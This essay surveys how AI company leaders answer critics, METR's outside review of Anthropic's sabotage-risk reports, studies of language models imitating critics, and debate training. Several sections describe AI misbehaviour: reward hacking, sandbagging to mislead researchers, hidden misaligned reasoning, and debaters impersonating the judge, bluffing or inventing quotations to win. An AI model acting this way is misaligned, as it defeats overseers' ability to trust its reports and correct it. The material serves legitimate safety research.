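Some of the objections Amodei attributes to unnamed critics are very good. In the 2024 essay he asks, "What about clinical trials?" Kapoor and colleagues raised the same objection two years later. Amodei replies that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Drugs with large effects get through faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, for example. A critic could reply that a vaccine protects within weeks, while it might take decades to show that a drug against ageing works. Amodei partly anticipates this, saying that such drugs will need a quicker way to measure results.

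Dario Amodei's best objector appears in his 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", where he argues that AI could help an ordinary person make a biological weapon. He first answers sceptics who said in 2023 that everything an attacker needed was on Google, and who then "retreated" to saying that AI couldn't help with the whole process. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

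Amodei then says the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that being able to make a weapon doesn't mean anyone will. A disease might infect the attacker and would be hard to aim at particular people. The work would also take months, and most disturbed people lack the patience. Amodei answers that motives change and that terrorists can be very patient, but he grants that he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. He presents this steelman as his own rather than attributing it to his opponents, so it doesn't misrepresent anyone.

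He is less thorough about critics of Anthropic's own experiments. He says some people object that the tests in which models misbehave are artificial, because researchers set up situations that almost invite bad behaviour. He replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. In one experiment, a model cheated in real training environments after being told not to, "decided it must be a 'bad person'", and then behaved badly in other ways.

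That is a strong answer to the charge of artificiality, but Summerfield and colleagues had made a broader complaint in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, and criticised the AI research for relying on anecdotes and readily attributing human traits to machines. Amodei's description of what the model "decided" is open to the second criticism.

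Amodei gives the best reply to Altman on jobs. Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but says that people will find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. Amodei argues that earlier machines took over only a small part of what people can do, so displaced workers could move to other work, as farm workers did when they went into factories. But an AI that matches people's general mental abilities, he argues, would also be good at the new jobs.

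Amodei's treatment of objections about jobs has weaknesses. He agrees that some businesses will take years to adopt AI, but says this will only delay the effect on jobs because startups will replace the slow ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect the change to take decades, could reply that a startup can't easily replace a court or a public hospital. Amodei is less certain about jobs that need a human touch, but he doubts that there are enough of them. His evidence includes his sister's preference for Claude's bedside manner over her doctors' during a difficult pregnancy, but one customer's satisfaction, reported by the company's chief executive, is weak evidence about the labour market.

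Altman answers the easier version of the environmental objection. He writes that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water. Kumar and colleagues, who also think people worry too much about single queries, put the agreed range at 0.3 to 3 watt-hours and 10 to 25 millilitres. Altman's electricity figure is near the bottom of that range. His water figure, about 0.3 millilitres, is at most a thirtieth of theirs, perhaps because the two estimates cover different uses of water.

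All these amounts are tiny, but the stronger objection is about the total, which matters more because Altman predicts ever faster construction of data centres in the same passage. Kumar and colleagues take seriously the argument that AI's environmental impact may double or triple within five years while electricity supply grows more slowly, leading companies to burn more fossil fuel. They find it far from conclusive, since AI might also cut emissions elsewhere.

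Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts, then objected that Altman's essay tries to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't be. Altman lists solving alignment as the first step on the best path forward, ahead of making superintelligence cheap and widely available, but he gives no reason to think anyone will complete the first step before the second begins. In July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that Altman was finally thinking about what comes after superintelligence.

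### Should they build it at all?

The objection that most threatens an AI company is that it should stop building AI. Amodei calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company refuses to build powerful AI, another will build it almost as quickly, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He sees no way to enforce an agreement with those countries.

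Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement that would cover those countries too, and they could draw a reply from Amodei's own essay. He says denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them is a simple and extremely effective way to slow it down. If so, governments could use control over chips to help enforce a halt. The reply isn't decisive, because he thinks this would work for only a few years before China learned to make its own. But if he had given the reply to an invented critic, he would have had to explain why a few years are enough for his plan and not for theirs.

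His description of the people who want drastic action is also unflattering. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top" and used language that sounded like religion or science fiction. He quotes none of them. He treats their argument more carefully. He rejects the claim that training will inevitably make AI seek power, but accepts "a more moderate and more robust version": training is unpredictable, some strange behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and a very capable AI with such behaviour could threaten humanity. This is close to Yoshua Bengio's worry.

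Anthropic's constitution addresses the related objection that the company builds AI while believing it may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. Askell and colleagues write, "We don't think this is a contradiction", and call the decision a calculated bet. They argue that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier.

An accusation of contradiction is easy to answer, because taking a risk to avoid a worse one isn't contradictory. A stronger critic would question the premise that powerful AI is coming "regardless". Another leading company adds to the competition, which may bring powerful AI sooner, and the constitution describes commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission. Near its end, the constitution concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and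 under less commercial pressure. It therefore accepts much of the stronger critic's view of the world, but still defends Anthropic's bet.

Claude's Constitution is fairer to people who would prefer strict rules. Before explaining why Claude should mostly use judgment, it acknowledges that rules are more transparent, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate. It doesn't claim to have removed the disadvantages of judgment, and it says that parts of the thinking behind it may later look "deeply wrong". It could have added that judgment makes disobedience harder to interpret as a warning sign, because a model trained to use judgment may be working as intended when it disobeys, while a model trained to follow rules is not. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi asks the more practical question of how Anthropic should amend the document and who should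 be in charge of that.

### A reviewer with access

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered whether the company's models might act on bad goals of their own and so contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report in October 2025, together with an internal review and an independent one by the evaluator METR.

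METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says the reviewers had access to material the public could not see. They read the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review. They also received sample data from alignment tests of the model and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was not dangerously autonomous. They sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. Their questions included ones about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. They still had to assume that many of the answers were given in good faith.

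METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed several of the arguments. The most important dispute was over the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. If that is true, any complicated plot should be visible in the model's written reasoning. METR replied that the model might not need to write out simple thoughts, such as noticing that it is being tested. It could therefore be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning by "instinct" without the tests revealing it. METR considered this unlikely, and it only slightly reduced their confidence that the risk was low.

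The reviewers also disagreed with Anthropic about sandbagging, which means performing badly on purpose. Anthropic had argued that a scheming model would gain little by hiding its abilities, because the company would then use it less widely and give it fewer chances to do harm. The reviewers answered that a patient model might hide its abilities to mislead researchers about the long-term trend while it waited for a better opportunity. They added that vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) is very weak evidence that a model is bad at complex tasks. An author inventing a critic would have to doubt his own evidence to think of either objection.

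The exchange changed both documents. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor. Anthropic fixed many of the problems before publication, though some of the remaining issues were new. It also followed the reviewers' recommendation to add information about how Opus 4 differed from earlier models. The final report therefore makes a stronger argument than Anthropic's first version, and readers can see the remaining objections in the published review.

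Anthropic kept considerable control over what became public. It chose the redactions, which covered matters such as how it trains models and filters data, and asked the reviewers to comment on them. The reviewers judged the redactions reasonable but could not publish the company's answers to their main checklist. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) mentions that some previous arrangements with companies required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval, but this general remark isn't evidence that Anthropic vetoed anything in 2025. The companies in the 2026 project had no right to approve the published report, although METR warns that the project wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

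Outside review of Anthropic's reports continued in 2026. METR (2026) reviewed a February draft of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version from March. It saw five passages that the public version omits, received answers to more than two dozen questions, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revised one. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the original and updated versions of Anthropic's argument about the risks of letting AI automate research. Such a reviewer does well on the reply test because it can press a point until the company changes its text. But it answers the company's question, which is whether particular models are dangerous.

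### What insiders said in autumn 2026

*AISN #81* (September 2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, so it doesn't count as the company's reply to Coxon.

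By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, and he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). Neither statement contradicts Robinson, since a company can add controls because its culture is bad.

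The sampled texts cover Coxon's first objection fairly well. Amodei discusses extinction at length, and Clark says he is deeply afraid. Amodei calls misalignment a real risk "with a measurable probability" but gives no figure, and he writes that humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk is compatible with that, but many readers would not call a 90% chance of survival good odds.

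None of the five texts includes a critic who says the author's own company is behaving irresponsibly. Amodei comes closest. He lists AI companies among the actors that might misuse AI to seize power and says their governance deserves a lot of scrutiny. But his examples of bad conduct come from unnamed competitors, such as those that have been negligent about the sexualisation of children.

Altman's essay also leaves out Robinson's complaint. Robinson resigned more than a year after the essay was written, so Altman could not have responded to that complaint, but he had already heard a similar one. When Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, left in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". An executive has obvious reasons not to invent a critic who says this, and an outsider would have trouble writing one in any detail.

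On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which challenges the bet in Anthropic's constitution that safety-minded people do more good at the frontier than away from it.

An external review of a risk report would not settle that disagreement. Hubinger co-wrote the internal review that Anthropic released in 2025, and he could regard the current models as low-risk and still fear what their successors might do within ten years. METR agreed that Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of catastrophic sabotage. Coxon could have accepted that finding and resigned anyway, because he objected to the companies' direction.

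## Can a language model voice a critic faithfully?

Few authors can get a reviewer like METR, but anyone can ask a language model to play the critic. The advantage of a model-generated critic over one the author invents is that it may raise an objection the author has never met, because developers train models on far more writing by real critics than most authors have read. It's less clear whether the model will state the objection as its holders would. Researchers have studied this mostly with political views, which are easy to survey, and hardly at all with views about AI.

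### How a model plays a critic

The author starts with a prompt that assigns a view, such as "You are a sceptic about AI. Object to this essay." The model then writes a reply one word or part of a word at a time, picking each from the continuations its training makes likely. Developers first train the model on a huge collection of text, so it learns how people write as sceptics and how they write about sceptics. Later they reward replies that people or other models rate highly, which tends to favour polite and balanced answers.

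*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) describes a problem caused by the first stage. Online text rarely records what kind of person wrote it, and when a passage names a group, the writer is often an outsider. The same is probably true of the label "AI sceptic", which Casey Newton applied to other people and Melanie Mitchell rejected. A model told to be an AI sceptic may therefore reproduce what the sceptics' opponents say about them.

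Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's objection that AI will spread slowly makes a good test case. A faithful version needs at least four points:

- AI's abilities may keep improving quickly.
- People and organisations adopt new tools more slowly than laboratories invent them.
- Economic and social transformation will therefore take decades.
- A discontinuity, such as AI automating AI research, could change this.

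A model could spoil the objection in three ways. The lines in this table are made up.

| Failure | What the model might write | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Caricature: the model exaggerates the view's most recognisable feature | "AI is hype, and businesses will never find a use for it." | The acceptance of rapid progress |
| Drift: the critic moves towards the model's own view | "Adoption takes time, but AI may soon remove the obstacles, so both sides have a point." | The conclusion that change will take decades |
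| Loss of variety: supposedly different critics make the same case | Ten critics each say that organisations need time to adapt. | Daron Acemoglu's arithmetic, and worries about power and loss of control |

Under the five tests for invented critics, a caricature fails on recognition, a critic who drifts fails on reply because it gives way too soon, and a group of critics who are all alike fails on coverage. The lack of variety is the hardest of these failures to notice, because each of the ten speeches might satisfy Narayanan on its own.

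### Caricature

Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, compared six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families with 1,186 X users who had posted about the 2024 American election. The models replied to the same posts the users had answered. In one condition, a model received only a score for the user's political leaning, and in the other it received the user's profile and 30 of the user's posts.

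The extra material made the replies more consistent with the users' politics but also more extreme. When DeepSeek played Republican users, the share of its replies that took the Republican side rose from about 45% to 95%. But when it played neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The models also overused partisan symbols. The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in the users' own, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often. The models distorted right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. The larger Gemini model did better than the others, and with the extra material it came closest to the users' real political output.

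Narayanan and Kapoor published the book *AI Snake Oil* in 2024. A model given a sample of their work might repeat "snake oil" and leave out their view that AI will become far more advanced.

Some of the exaggeration comes from how people word the prompt. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) turned answers to the 2020 American National Election Studies survey into descriptions of respondents for models to play. If a respondent had rated a group at 90 or more out of 100, the description said "You love" that group, and if the rating was 10 or less, it said "You hate" that group. The models then rated both parties on the same scale. With the full descriptions, the gap between ratings of a respondent's own party and the other party was 15 points wider in the models' answers than in the survey. Deleting the love and hate sentences reduced the gap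 to the survey figure.

That deletion did not fix everything. With full descriptions, every simulated Democrat and Republican called members of the other party hypocritical, selfish and mean. These judgments softened only when the researchers also deleted the sentence naming the person's party, and no version of the descriptions matched all the human figures. The main results come from GPT-4o mini, an older model, but the pattern was similar in three others, including GPT-5.4 mini.

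Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause is salience. A survey records people's opinions but not how much they care about them, while a model applies every sentence of its description all the time. An author who has a model play Narayanan with the instruction "You are deeply sceptical of AI hype" creates much the same problem, because Narayanan spends a good deal of his time on other subjects, such as how AI could help people do their jobs.

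Wang and colleagues tested whether models sound more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. They recruited 3,200 people covering 16 identities, and asked some to answer as themselves and others to imitate a group they did not belong to. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two smaller models answered the same questions. When the models described life in America as a person with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures of similarity for each of four models). GPT-4's answer about immigration in that role mentioned not being able to see the faces of people at the border, which few people with poor eyesight would think relevant to immigration policy.

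The effect did not appear when the models judged whether messages were offensive, and changing the prompt reduced it elsewhere. When the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man", replies in the role of a Black man or woman were usually closer to what Black participants wrote. Names appear beside people's own writing more often than labels do. For the same reason, "Arvind Narayanan" may be a better prompt than "an AI sceptic", at least for critics who publish a lot under their own names.

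### Drift towards the model's view

A model's "own view" here means only the side it takes when the prompt does not assign one. The best-known evidence of drift comes from *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-3.5 and two smaller models, Mistral and Solar, to create 40 Republican and 40 Democratic characters. The characters debated climate change, racism, gun violence and illegal immigration. A third speaker, whose whole description was "You are an American", showed the model's default position. Every few turns, each speaker rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10.

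The default speaker kept its position while the partisans moved towards it. On three of the four topics the default was close to the Democrats' position, so the Republicans moved the most. The Republicans moved the same way when the researchers removed the default speaker, and even when two Republicans talked only to each other. Real people tend to do the opposite. In a British experiment that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite, groups of like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters became more polarised after discussing government policy.

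To test whether the model's default views caused the drift, the researchers changed them. They had a Mistral model playing a Republican answer 100 political questions 20 times each, then trained the model on those answers. When they reran the debates with the original character descriptions, all the speakers shifted towards the new, more Republican default. This is much stronger evidence than the drift alone, which might have come from the arguments in the debates.

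In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with more specific questions and five other models, including Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o mini. They used Mistral to score the speeches instead of asking the speakers to rate themselves. Republicans again moved towards the neutral speaker and the Democrats. Two speakers from the same party again did not harden each other's views, and when both were Republicans, one often abandoned its role and argued the other side.

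But when a neutral speaker joined them, pairs of Republicans became more extreme on illegal immigration, and pairs of Democrats on gun violence and abortion. The researchers had told partisans to win over the neutral speaker, so perhaps having someone to persuade kept them in role. With ten debates per setting and a small model as judge, the result is suggestive at best. It does show that drift depends on how the author sets up the conversation as well as on the model.

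Today's models are much better at arguing for a side they would not choose. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and three models with downloadable weights on 220 contested questions, 20 of them about how far to trust AI. They first made each model choose a side. Then, in fresh conversations, they requested the strongest argument for each side in turn. Two other models scored every reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score favours the side the model had chosen. If s₁ is the score when the request was for the model's own side and s₂ the score when it was for the other side, then

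own influence = (s₁ + s₂) / 2,

request influence = (s₁ − s₂) / 2.

A perfect advocate scores +4 when asked to argue one side and −4 when asked to argue the other, which gives an own influence of 0 and a request influence of 4. A model that ignored the request and always argued its own side would have an own influence of 4 and a request influence of 0. The six models averaged 3.87 for request influence, with an own influence near zero.

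The models behaved differently when a user mentioned leaning towards one side and wanted help thinking the question through. When the user leaned against the model's own side, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way as the model. Of the replies that argued against the user, 85% did not reveal that the model had taken a side.

Pradhan and colleagues also found a signal inside the three downloadable models for whether a request agreed with the model's own side. Pushing that signal the other way reversed the advice from two of the models, but all three still argued any side they were given at nearly full strength. An author should therefore ask for the strongest case for Narayanan's objection, because asking for help deciding whether he is right may bring in the model's view of him.

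These were single replies, so they don't show whether a current model would hold Narayanan's position through a long argument. Changing position at the right moment may be even harder. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) recorded the views of 391 people on topics such as universal basic income before and after they read three messages from peers. A model then played each person, prompted with that person's starting view, background and personality. The models struggled to reproduce how people's beliefs changed. A scripted critic's concession is only as realistic as the author's guess about what would persuade a real critic, and these models also seem bad at predicting that.

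A model's stance can also move towards the author's. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) varied the wording of political questions for ten models. Building one side's assumptions into the question instead of the other's moved the answers by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale. Changing only the disputed terms moved them by 0.74 points, and switched which side the model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for downloadable models and 4.2% for closed ones. Users' stated politics had a larger effect than any other detail they gave about themselves. The models were answering questions rather than playing an assigned role, but an optimist who asks about "the AI revolution" might still get a more agreeable critic than one who asks about "AI products".

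Even a real person's view can get lost when a model does the writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a model than among people who had none. A critic who lets a model draft an objection may likewise end up with a much weaker one.

### Loss of variety

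*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,039 short essays that people wrote for 195 New York Times debates with essays on the same questions by GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax models. Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique, meaning that nobody else in a comparable sample from that debate made substantially the same one. When the comparison used one typical argument from each model, 3.4% were unique.

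One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models generated the argument that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop chasing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made the same argument. Others wrote that hygiene standards differ between cultures, or that religious purification is a search for the sacred. Neither point appeared in any model's typical answer.

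At least one human writer had made substantially the same argument as the models in 77% of cases, so most of these critics would pass the source test. Asking for variety also helped a good deal. When the researchers requested a set of essays that differed as widely as possible, 82% of Gemini's main arguments were unique, a higher share than the human writers achieved. But none of the human writers had made many of the new arguments, and a typical model still recovered only about half of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models recovered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made.

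An author who wants the five standard objections to AI optimism can probably get them by asking a few models for varied answers. The models seem less likely to produce one-off objections. Cindy Wu raised one in a reply to Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that defining a measure an AI can't game is most of the work. Her reply was among the best he received.

Giving a model the critic's conclusion does not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues also gave models each writer's main argument, tone and a short biography, then had the models write the essay. When one model wrote for different people who shared a main argument, on average 18.4% of its supporting points were unique, compared with 41.0% of the points those people made themselves. The models used general principles and phrases like "research indicates", while the human writers named particular cases, such as Hurricane Sandy in an argument about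 flood protection. Given only Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, a model might well write that regulated industries are slow to change, which is true but much easier to dismiss than the example of a clinical trial in which researchers must wait five years to learn whether patients survive.

Wang and colleagues found the same flattening within groups. In 100 replies, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 usually covered only about three of the five answer categories. The researchers raised GPT-4's temperature, which makes its word choices more random, but the text turned to nonsense before its opinions varied as much as people's. They attribute this to the first stage of training, which rewards a model for predicting the most likely text. A model trained this way would tend to give a critic the most common objections.

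Using another model to choose the best of several drafts can make the critic's voice less faithful. All six automatic evaluators that Kim and colleagues ran tended to rate common arguments above unique ones. When a person and a model had made the same main argument, five of the six rated the model's essay higher in 89% to 100% of debates. One of those five, which scored the quality of the argument, did so in 96%. Models may write better short essays than the people did, or the evaluators may be biased towards the way models write.

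### Would the critics recognise themselves?

AI companies test whether their models treat opposing political views equally. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should be able to pass the ideological Turing test. Its evaluation used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. A pair might ask for a persuasive essay from a Democratic point of view and then from a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally detailed, engaged and well supported.

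| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic graded its competitors with its own model, which is a reason for suspicion. But it published the method, and two rivals scored slightly higher than Claude. GPT-5 also agreed with Claude's grades 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Still, agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes called a pair of replies even-handed when one sounded helpful but had not done what the prompt asked.

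The larger problem is that the evaluation compares the two replies with each other and not with anything a Democrat or Republican has said, so two equally detailed caricatures could get full marks. The test by Pradhan and colleagues similarly measures how strongly a reply backs a side without checking whether people on that side would give those reasons. Wang and colleagues came closer by comparing the models' answers with what members of each group wrote, but they measured how similar the texts were and did not ask the members what they thought of the imitations.

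People set a fairly high standard for voicing opponents faithfully. In *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test*, Democrats and Republicans wrote 100 words explaining why they belonged to either their own party or the other one, and both sides imitated their opponents convincingly. Petrova (2026) reports in *Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility* that people were also generally good at describing views they disagreed with. But Americans hear both parties' arguments all the time, and an author who has met few critics of AI may not do as well. Such an author probably has the most to gain from a model's help, but is also the least able to tell when the model has produced a caricature.

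None of these studies tested whether people would accept a model's version of their own view. The trial suggested earlier, in which real critics try to spot invented ones, would work here too. Until somebody runs it, an author can put Narayanan and Kapoor's essay into the prompt, request the strongest case for its thesis, and check the result against the four points above. That should catch a caricature or a critic whose position has drifted, but it can't reveal an objection missing from both the essay and the model's response.

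## Does debate training inherit the weakness of scripted opposition?

In AI debate, developers reward the critic for winning the argument, whereas a model that has only been told to play a critic gets no such reward. The method is mainly a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three were at OpenAI. Irving is the researcher who debated Yudkowsky in August 2026.

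### How the debate game works

The simplest version has two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, and a human judge. Both debaters see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so anything that improves one debater's chance of winning reduces the other's. Training adjusts the debaters to win more often. After training, users can take a debater's first answer without holding a debate.

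Suppose two debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither mentions the beaches or the average temperatures. A debate follows only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument, but its result gives some evidence about the rest, because each debater had a reason to choose the line most damaging to the other's case.

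Debate training works only if it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call this their central claim, and say that experiments must show whether it holds in any given setting. In their best illustration, Alice states how many primes there are below a trillion, which is too many for the judge to count. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about forty rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

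Irving and colleagues proved that a debate judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. This class includes the problems a computer can solve quickly (P), those whose answers it can check quickly (NP), and probably much more. The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole picture, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six chosen by the debaters. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them, a restriction that few arguments in words have.

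### Which faults of invented critics remain?

An author may write a weak critic because the author wants to win, because the critic knows only what the author knows, or because the people the critic represents cannot reply. Debate training removes the first cause, because Bob earns his reward by defeating Alice even if the developers like her answer.

The rules also make Bob's position better than a devil's advocate's. Both debaters choose which answer to defend, and they may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a lie. Bob also needs to expose only one flaw, even if Alice has given ten arguments. This could be unfair to Alice if her case combines many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that Bob can attack a weak point only if Alice has overstated it.

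Debate training doesn't remove the critic's lack of knowledge, because one model usually plays both parts. Irving and colleagues had good reason to want two evenly matched copies, since an Alice much stronger than Bob might tell lies that he couldn't refute. But if the model has learned something false, neither copy is likely to object to it. Rewarding Bob gives him a reason to search harder, but he may not know enough to find the error.

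Bob doesn't speak for any real critic, so debate misrepresents nobody. But the judge decides which objections count, and a debater can win without being right by exploiting the judge's mistakes, which is called judge hacking. Irving and colleagues worried that people would believe whatever they wanted to hear. They also admitted that training an AI to be as convincing as possible "sounds dangerous", but thought that attempts to reduce the competition made things worse. For instance, if both debaters earned a reward for seeming honest, they could agree on the same lie.

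### Training a critic to win

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report the fullest test so far in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the rewards. They trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both Alice and Bob. Alice solved a competition mathematics problem, and Bob wrote a critique of her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether her final answer was correct.

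The judge stayed the same throughout training and was never given the true answers. The researchers sampled its verdict eight times for each debate and rewarded each debater with its share of the votes, so six votes for Alice earned her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. They compared this with training Alice without Bob, and with rewarding her directly for matching the true answer.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
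|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Adding Bob recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the judge's rewards and true answers, or about 45%, though the gain is small in absolute terms. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

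The results after the peak matter more, because developers who have no true answers can't tell when to stop training and so need a method that doesn't get worse if they continue too long. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and was doing so about 90% of the time before training was a third complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, these tricks did not come to dominate, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

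However, Bob did not become fair. One version of his instructions made him an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions and raise only serious errors. Another told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. By the end of training he behaved the same way under both, because the reward affected him more than the instructions did. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later. He sometimes pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but some of his other objections were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Invented critics usually have the opposite fault of conceding too easily.

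The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she did so at first, and once wrote that she was "supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, she soon ignored the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

These results depended on limiting Bob to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. However, Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

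Bob behaved worse with a weaker judge. The researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and kept its verdicts under fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Bob then began to bluff, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the question. Letting Alice reply helped a good deal, and her accuracy was nearly as high as with the stronger judge. The judge made better decisions, but the exchange became less honest because Alice also used capital letters and accusations in her replies.

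Ignorance only partly explains Bob's bluffing. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded him for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and he learned to do it well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth instead, he improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from. Either way, a critic can recognize a wrong answer and still fail to persuade the judge.

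Kenton and colleagues also tried critics that did not learn during training, and these did no better than having no critic. This suggests that prompting a model to object may not bring the same benefit. The evidence is mixed, though, because they cite another experiment in which adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising that critic added little. That experiment imitated training by picking the best of several attempts, so it may have missed tactics that a critic learns only gradually.

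A concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss was less reassuring. Its researchers trained an open Qwen model on easier mathematics problems, also with a weaker judge. Alice's accuracy rose, but her critic learned to win with spurious objections. It used harsh, emotional language to call correct solutions incomplete. In longer debates it learned to agree with the solution at first and then condemn it in the last turn, when nobody could reply. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, so it had less mathematics left to learn. That may partly explain the result, but in both experiments the critic learned what would fool the judge.

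### When does a critic help the judge?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied judges without training any of the models. It compared debate, in which one model argues for its proposed answer and a critic can agree or disagree, with consultancy, in which the proposer argues alone. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles in a public ARC-AGI-2 set. The measure, macro-F1, averages how well the judge recognises correct and incorrect answers, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

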